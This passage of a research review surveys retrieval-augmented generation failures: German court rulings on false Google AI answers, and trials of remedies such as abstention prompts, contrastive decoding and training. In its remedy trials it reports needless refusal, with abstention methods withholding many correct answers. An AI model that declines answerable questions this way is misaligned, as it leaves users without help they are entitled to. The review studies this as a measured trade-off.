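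The judges prohibited most of the disputed statements, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation, but refused to prohibit two. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, dates the ruling to 12 June, but the judgment is dated 28 May. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the theory of liability unusual but the falsehood ordinary. The injunction is interim, and Google plans to appeal. Google told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews provide accurate information, according to the trade magazine Security Management. The publishers complained about two particular overviews, so Google's claim doesn't address their complaint even if it is right.

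### Why conflation reaches the courts

On 24 September 2026, the Regional Court of Aachen ruled on a similar dispute, in which an answer from Google's AI Mode had attributed facts about another person to a doctor. Another suit, *Keene v. Google*, is pending, and its claims are still allegations. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, discusses a Berlin decision that arose from different facts. Like the Munich case, it raised the question of when a platform must treat an AI answer as its own statement.

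Victims of conflation are unusually well placed to sue, so these cases do not show that it is the most common failure. A victim can find the error by searching for their own name, suffers damage to their reputation, and can show that the facts belong to someone else. By contrast, a customer who relies on invented postage terms loses only the price of a parcel, and a client whose lawyer relied on an overruled case may never learn that a research tool supplied it.

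The Munich judges also argued that Google should be liable because the publishers might otherwise have had nobody to sue. The victim of a defamatory search result can sue the person who wrote the page, but in a conflation no page makes the false claim, so the only possible defendant is the company that generated the claim.

Errors about things are harder to take to court than errors about people. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes a Frankfurt case in which a group of doctors objected to an AI Overview that gave a false account of how surgeons perform a penis enlargement. Because the overview named no one whose reputation it could damage, the doctors relied on competition law, arguing that it reduced visits to their website. Their application failed. The error could have come from the model's memory, from an inaccurate web page or from mixing up two procedures.

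The best-known court cases about AI errors are of little help with the other four failures. In those cases, judges reprimanded lawyers, including one in New York who relied on ChatGPT in 2023, for citing decisions that a chatbot had invented. Unless the chatbot searched a collection first, an invented decision is an ordinary hallucination from memory, not a failure of retrieval-augmented generation.

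Audits that check one claim at a time have the opposite bias. Xu and colleagues' method might well have counted the worst sentence in MacIsaac's overview as supported, since a cited article presumably reported that a man named MacIsaac had been convicted.

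## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to prevent unsupported answers by changing the prompt, how the model picks words, how it is trained, or the steps before and after it writes. Each change can have side effects. A system could avoid unsupported answers by declining every question, or avoid overriding its documents by repeating whatever they contain, but it would not be very useful.

### Telling the model to decline

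The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to abstain if the documents lack the answer. Setiawan tested it in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026) on three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models received the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one set, every passage came from a source with the answer. In another, the search had ranked all five passages highly, but none contained the answer. In a third, one passage gave a false answer and the other four gave none. For example, a passage about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you" named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

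Setiawan counted any answer to the second or third set as a failure. Two of the five policies ran the model again without documents. The conflict check abstained if the model confidently gave a different answer without documents than it did with the passages. The entailment check used a separate model and abstained if any passage contradicted the answer given without documents.

| Policy | Answered when no passage had the answer | Answered when one passage was false | Answered when all passages were good |
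|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also abstain if they are insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also reason about this first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Conflict check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Entailment check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The instruction to abstain almost stopped the models from answering when the passages contained no answer, though this was already uncommon. It also made them withdraw 378 answers they had given from good passages, and 45.8% of those answers had been correct.

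The instruction failed with the false passage because it tells models to check whether the passages contain enough information, and a passage naming Anne Archer does. Models that reason first apply the same test at greater length. Of the answers that models gave despite the instruction, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct. Repeating the planted name is faithful to the context, so it does not count as any of the five failures. The remaining third matched neither the planted answer nor the correct one. Some may have been the planted answer in other words, but others may have been inventions that the models would not have offered if given five unhelpful passages.

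The conflict check reduced the number of answers based on false passages, but it also withheld half of the answers that the models could otherwise get right. It can also reject correct documents. If the kettle shop changes its limit and the model still assigns high confidence to the old one, the system will decline to answer from a correct page. Setiawan offers both checks as diagnostic tools rather than finished remedies, and the results may not carry over to larger models.

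### Context-aware decoding

Before choosing each word, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, calculates the scores with and without the document and combines them:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it.

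The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The subtraction penalises words that the model would have favoured anyway. Suppose the kettle page gives 21 days and the model remembers 30:

| Answer | Score with the page | Score without it | New score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days, from the page | 2 | 0 | 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 3 |
| 30 days, from memory | 3 | 4 | 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 |

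If "30 days" (from memory) and "21 days" (from the page) are the only candidates, ordinary decoding gives "30 days" a probability of 73%, while the new scores give "21 days" a probability of 62%. The new score for "21 days" minus the one for "30 days" is 3α − 1, so "21 days" becomes the more likely answer once α exceeds one third.

The method doesn't help when the retrieved pages have no bearing on the question. Each answer then has the same score *s* with and without the pages, so the new score is (1 + α)*s* − α*s* = *s*, and an absence hallucination of this kind stays as likely as before. In conflation, both details come from the documents, so there is no obvious reason the method would separate them.

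With α = 1, LLaMA-30B's accuracy on passages with swapped names rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Its accuracy on the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so some of the gain probably came from better reading in general. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which already followed instructions well, gained only 4.1 points on the swapped passages and lost 3 points on the originals.

Context-aware decoding also made news summaries more faithful, by automatic measures. In one example, an ordinary summary gave a dead actor's age as 82, which the article didn't mention, and context-aware decoding left the age out. Adding such a detail is context interpolation, though the measures don't count invented details separately.

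*CoCoA* (2025) points out that a fixed α can over-correct when the document and the model's memory already agree. A later version, AdaCAD, therefore recalculates α for each word from the difference between the two sets of probabilities. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) compared several versions on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their own method, factorized contrastive decoding, makes one comparison with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage and another with a prompt that contains a passage from a different question.

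| Method | Change on passages that contradict memory | Change on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 points | −2.1 points |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | +7.2 | +0.8 |

The new method also helped somewhat when the passage lacked the answer and the prompt asked for the reply "unknown" in such cases. The share of "unknown" replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%, so half of the replies still failed to acknowledge that the answer was missing.

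Dynamic Contrastive Decoding comes closest to addressing conflation. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as a method that compares predictions based on different documents and gives more weight to the documents that seem useful. However, pages about two subjects with the same name can both seem useful, so the method may still conflate them.

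### When the document is false

In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the passages that contradicted the model's memory were false, so the gains in the first column also mean that models repeated false documents more often. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested correct and false documents separately. They first established which facts each model knew, then supplied a correct document where the model's memory was wrong and a false one where it was right. The figures show the share of correct answers. ARR is their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing.

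| Model | Correct document: ordinary | Context-aware | ARR | False document: ordinary | Context-aware | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% | 21.8% | 75.0% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% | 70.5% | 88.0% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 25.8% | 85.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% | 66.0% | 84.3% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 17.0% |

With a false document, context-aware decoding got under 1% of answers right, but ordinary decoding did little better. Context-aware decoding reduced accuracy more when the document was correct. Part of that loss came from how answers were worded, because the test required an exact match and the method made some models ramble or stop early. Qwen, for example, answered "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark". Lee and colleagues found a much smaller loss, perhaps because they used instruction-tuned models and mostly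 gave partial credit.

ARR strengthens the document's influence if the document makes the model more confident about the next word, and otherwise moves the scores back towards memory. It recovered many correct answers when the document was false, but lost 2 to 4 points in three of the four models when the document was correct. In the kettle example, the model's top answer has a probability of 98% without the page and 73% with it, so ARR would favour memory and keep "30 days", bringing back parametric override.

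All these methods need the model's scores, so they don't work with commercial services that return only text.

### Training to follow documents

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, changed the model itself. They wrote false passages about well-known facts and paired two replies to each question, one following the passage and one following the real facts. In one passage, the footballer Bobby Moore is an American and the United States has a president named Željko Komšić. Direct preference optimization, a training method that uses pairs of replies, then made the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely. These are the results on questions with one false fact:

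| Model | Followed the passage, before | After | Gave the remembered fact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 43.3% | 11.6% |

Training on the faithful replies alone barely helped, raising Qwen2's rate to 24.8%. A carefully worded prompt raised Qwen2's rate to 58.0% but slightly lowered Llama 3's. The starting rates look low partly because a reply that followed the passage but also mentioned the real fact didn't count as faithful.

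To check for side effects, Bi and colleagues ran the models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without documents. Scores changed by about two points at most, so the training did little damage to the models' memory. This check doesn't measure how the models respond to a wrong document, and the training rewards them for repeating false passages.

It is also unclear how Context-DPO affects interpolation. Every example in its training data has an answer in the passage, so the model is never trained to decline. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on complete contexts, it answered nearly every question whose answer they had removed. Context-DPO uses a different method and might not have the same effect, but developers should test for it. Bi and colleagues note that they had not extensively tested their models in typical retrieval systems.

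### Training to decline

For *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. On an unanswerable one, it earned 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. The table compares the result with simpler methods and altered versions of the training:

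| Version | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Training without a penalty for needless refusal | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

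Abstain-R1 declined unanswerable questions far more often and answerable ones only slightly more often. However, including unanswerable questions in training lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with the same training without them. Five examples in the prompt, with no training, produced most of the gain in refusals. On two other test sets, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by only 9 to 10 points.

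The questions also differ from retrieval tasks. One asks for the value of *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. Inventing a value for *y* resembles context interpolation, but the information is missing from the question rather than from a retrieved page.

Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model within a retrieval system to choose between answering, asking the user for a missing detail and abstaining. A user who asks about redundancy pay, for example, may need to give their length of service first. Abstention in the cases that called for it rose from 13.3% to 58.1%, and the hallucination rate fell from 42.7% to 33.8%.

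Before training the model, Baidya had tried to improve the pipeline with better chunking, a combination of search methods, reranking and a step where the model reviewed its own work, but the hallucination rate rose to 51.7%. Baidya suggests that better search finds more plausible evidence and so encourages the model to answer. This fits the drop in abstention that Thakur and colleagues found after repeated searching.

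Baidya concludes that only training can teach a model when to decline. Setiawan's results count against such a general claim, since a single instruction made models without that training decline almost every question whose answer was missing. However, Baidya's model also had to distinguish questions it should decline from those it should ask the user to clarify.

### Detecting conflicts before answering

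A system can also look for disagreements between retrieved passages before the model writes. Wang and colleagues' ConflictRAG compares every pair of passages. A small classifier labels each pair as having no conflict or a conflict of fact, time or opinion, and passes uncertain pairs to a language model. For a conflict of fact, ConflictRAG scores the sources on qualities such as authority and recency. For a conflict of time, it prefers the latest source, and for a conflict of opinion, it reports every side.

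| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 49.2% | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| One prompt to find, classify and resolve conflicts | 63.1% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9% | 71.4% | 65.8% |

A single prompt produced most of the improvement over ordinary retrieval. ConflictRAG led by a further 5.3 to 6.1 points, or 3.1 to 3.7 after allowing for the judge's possible preference for its annotated format.

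For temporal conflicts, 72.1% of answers were correct. Preferring the latest source should help when last year's kettle page appears beside this year's, but a newer page can also repeat an outdated rule. The classifier has no label for passages about different subjects. Given the two Ruth Calders, it might label their different birth dates a factual conflict and discard the passages about one of them.

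ConflictRAG also compares the model's answers with and without documents, much as Setiawan's conflict check does. When the answers differ, it follows the documents instead of abstaining. This guards against override but not against a false page. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had the model state its remembered answer and the document's answer separately, then identify where they conflict. On passages with swapped names, this scored 88.0%, compared with 79.3% for an instruction to watch for conflicts.

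*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Transparent Conflict Resolution, which gives the model three numbers with each question. They estimate whether the document is on the right topic, whether it agrees on the facts, and whether the model could answer from memory. Trained components turn these numbers into extra input that guides the answer. On one test with Llama 3 8B, a measure of how often retrieval repaired a gap in the model's knowledge rose from 42.4% to 69.2%. The model ran at 94% of its normal speed.

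It is unclear whether the remedy makes misleading documents less likely to override the model's knowledge. The abstract reports that they did so 29.3 points less often, but the results table shows an increase from 19.5% to 61.9% on a measure it labels as better when lower. Elsewhere the paper treats a fall in this measure as harmful, so the label may be wrong.

Another result suggests a risk of parametric override. When the model's estimated ability to answer from memory was above 0.7, the document changed the answer only 4% of the time. Ye and colleagues present this as a simple rule for when to trust memory, but it would be a bad rule for a shop with unusual return terms.

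### Citations, labels and later checks

*Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches remedies to types of hallucination. For outdated answers, it lists methods that restrict the search to recent sources. For claims without support, it lists methods that check a draft and then either search for more evidence or keep only the statements the check confirms. For contradictions, it includes prompts that require the model to attribute its claims to sources.

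Citations make an answer easier to check, but they don't prevent conflation, as the merged biographies in Chiang and Lee's test showed.

HoH found that models still used outdated passages even when the passages were dated. Ahmed and colleagues got much better results by stating when the old advice stopped applying, so the kettle page should carry a label such as "valid until 30 November", not just a publication date.

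The evidence for labeling passages with names is weaker. In AmbigDocs, models still mixed up different subjects with the same name when passages had article titles, but the titles may have helped. Running the same questions without the titles would show whether they did.

Checking each claim after generation can catch contradictions and made-up details, but it often misses conflation and can accept outdated claims. It also flags some correct claims, so a system that automatically deletes flagged claims will lose them.

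### Whether the five failures need different repairs

In this table, "benefit" and "harm" refer to measured effects on the failure itself. "Indirect" means that the test measured something close to it.

| Remedy | Parametric override | Context interpolation | Conflation | Temporal confusion | Absence hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to abstain | No test found | Benefit, indirect | No test found | No test found | Benefit |
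| Context-aware decoding and similar methods | Benefit | Small benefit | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Decoding that can favour memory (ARR) | Harm in three of four models | No test found | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Context-DPO | Benefit | No test found | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Training to decline | No test found | Benefit | No test found | No test found | Benefit |
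| Detecting conflicts first | Benefit, indirect | No test found | No test found | Benefit, indirect | No test found |
| Debate with one reader per document | No test found | No test found | Benefit, indirect | No test found | No test found |
| Repeated search | No test found | No test found | No test found | No test found | Harm |
| Dates on passages | Not its aim | Not its aim | Not its aim | Benefit if they show when a rule ends | Not its aim |
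| Names on passages | Not its aim | Not its aim | Unclear | Not its aim | Not its aim |
| Checking claims afterwards | Detects it | Detects it | Often misses it | Misses some cases | Detects it |

Some of the distinctions between the five failures clearly matter for choosing a remedy. Fixing override requires a model that gives more weight to its documents, while fixing absence hallucination requires one that recognizes when they don't help. Context-aware decoding amplifies the documents' influence on the answer, so it can reverse an override but has nothing useful to amplify when the documents are irrelevant. ConflictRAG provides the most direct evidence that sorting errors by type is worthwhile. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that classifies conflicts and treated them all as factual, correctness fell by 7.9 points. However, only their temporal conflict type overlaps closely with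 one of the five failures.

There is less support for separating interpolation from absence, because the same instructions and training reduce both. The distinction still helps an engineer decide whether to look for a badly split page or a missing one, but someone choosing how to change the model could treat them as one failure. Temporal confusion also has two forms. If the model uses outdated memory instead of a current page, the remedies for override apply. Following the documents more closely doesn't help when the search returns both an old page and a new one, because the model still lacks information about which is in force.

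Two of the main drawbacks in these trials, needless refusal and faithful repetition of a false document, fall outside the five labels. A team that tracked only the five failures could see only improvement while its system got worse in both ways.

The question remains partly open because many cells have no test. Researchers could extend Setiawan's design, which pairs the same question with several kinds of context, to all five failures and use it to compare remedies. If interpolation and absence rose and fell together under every remedy, one label would be enough for both.
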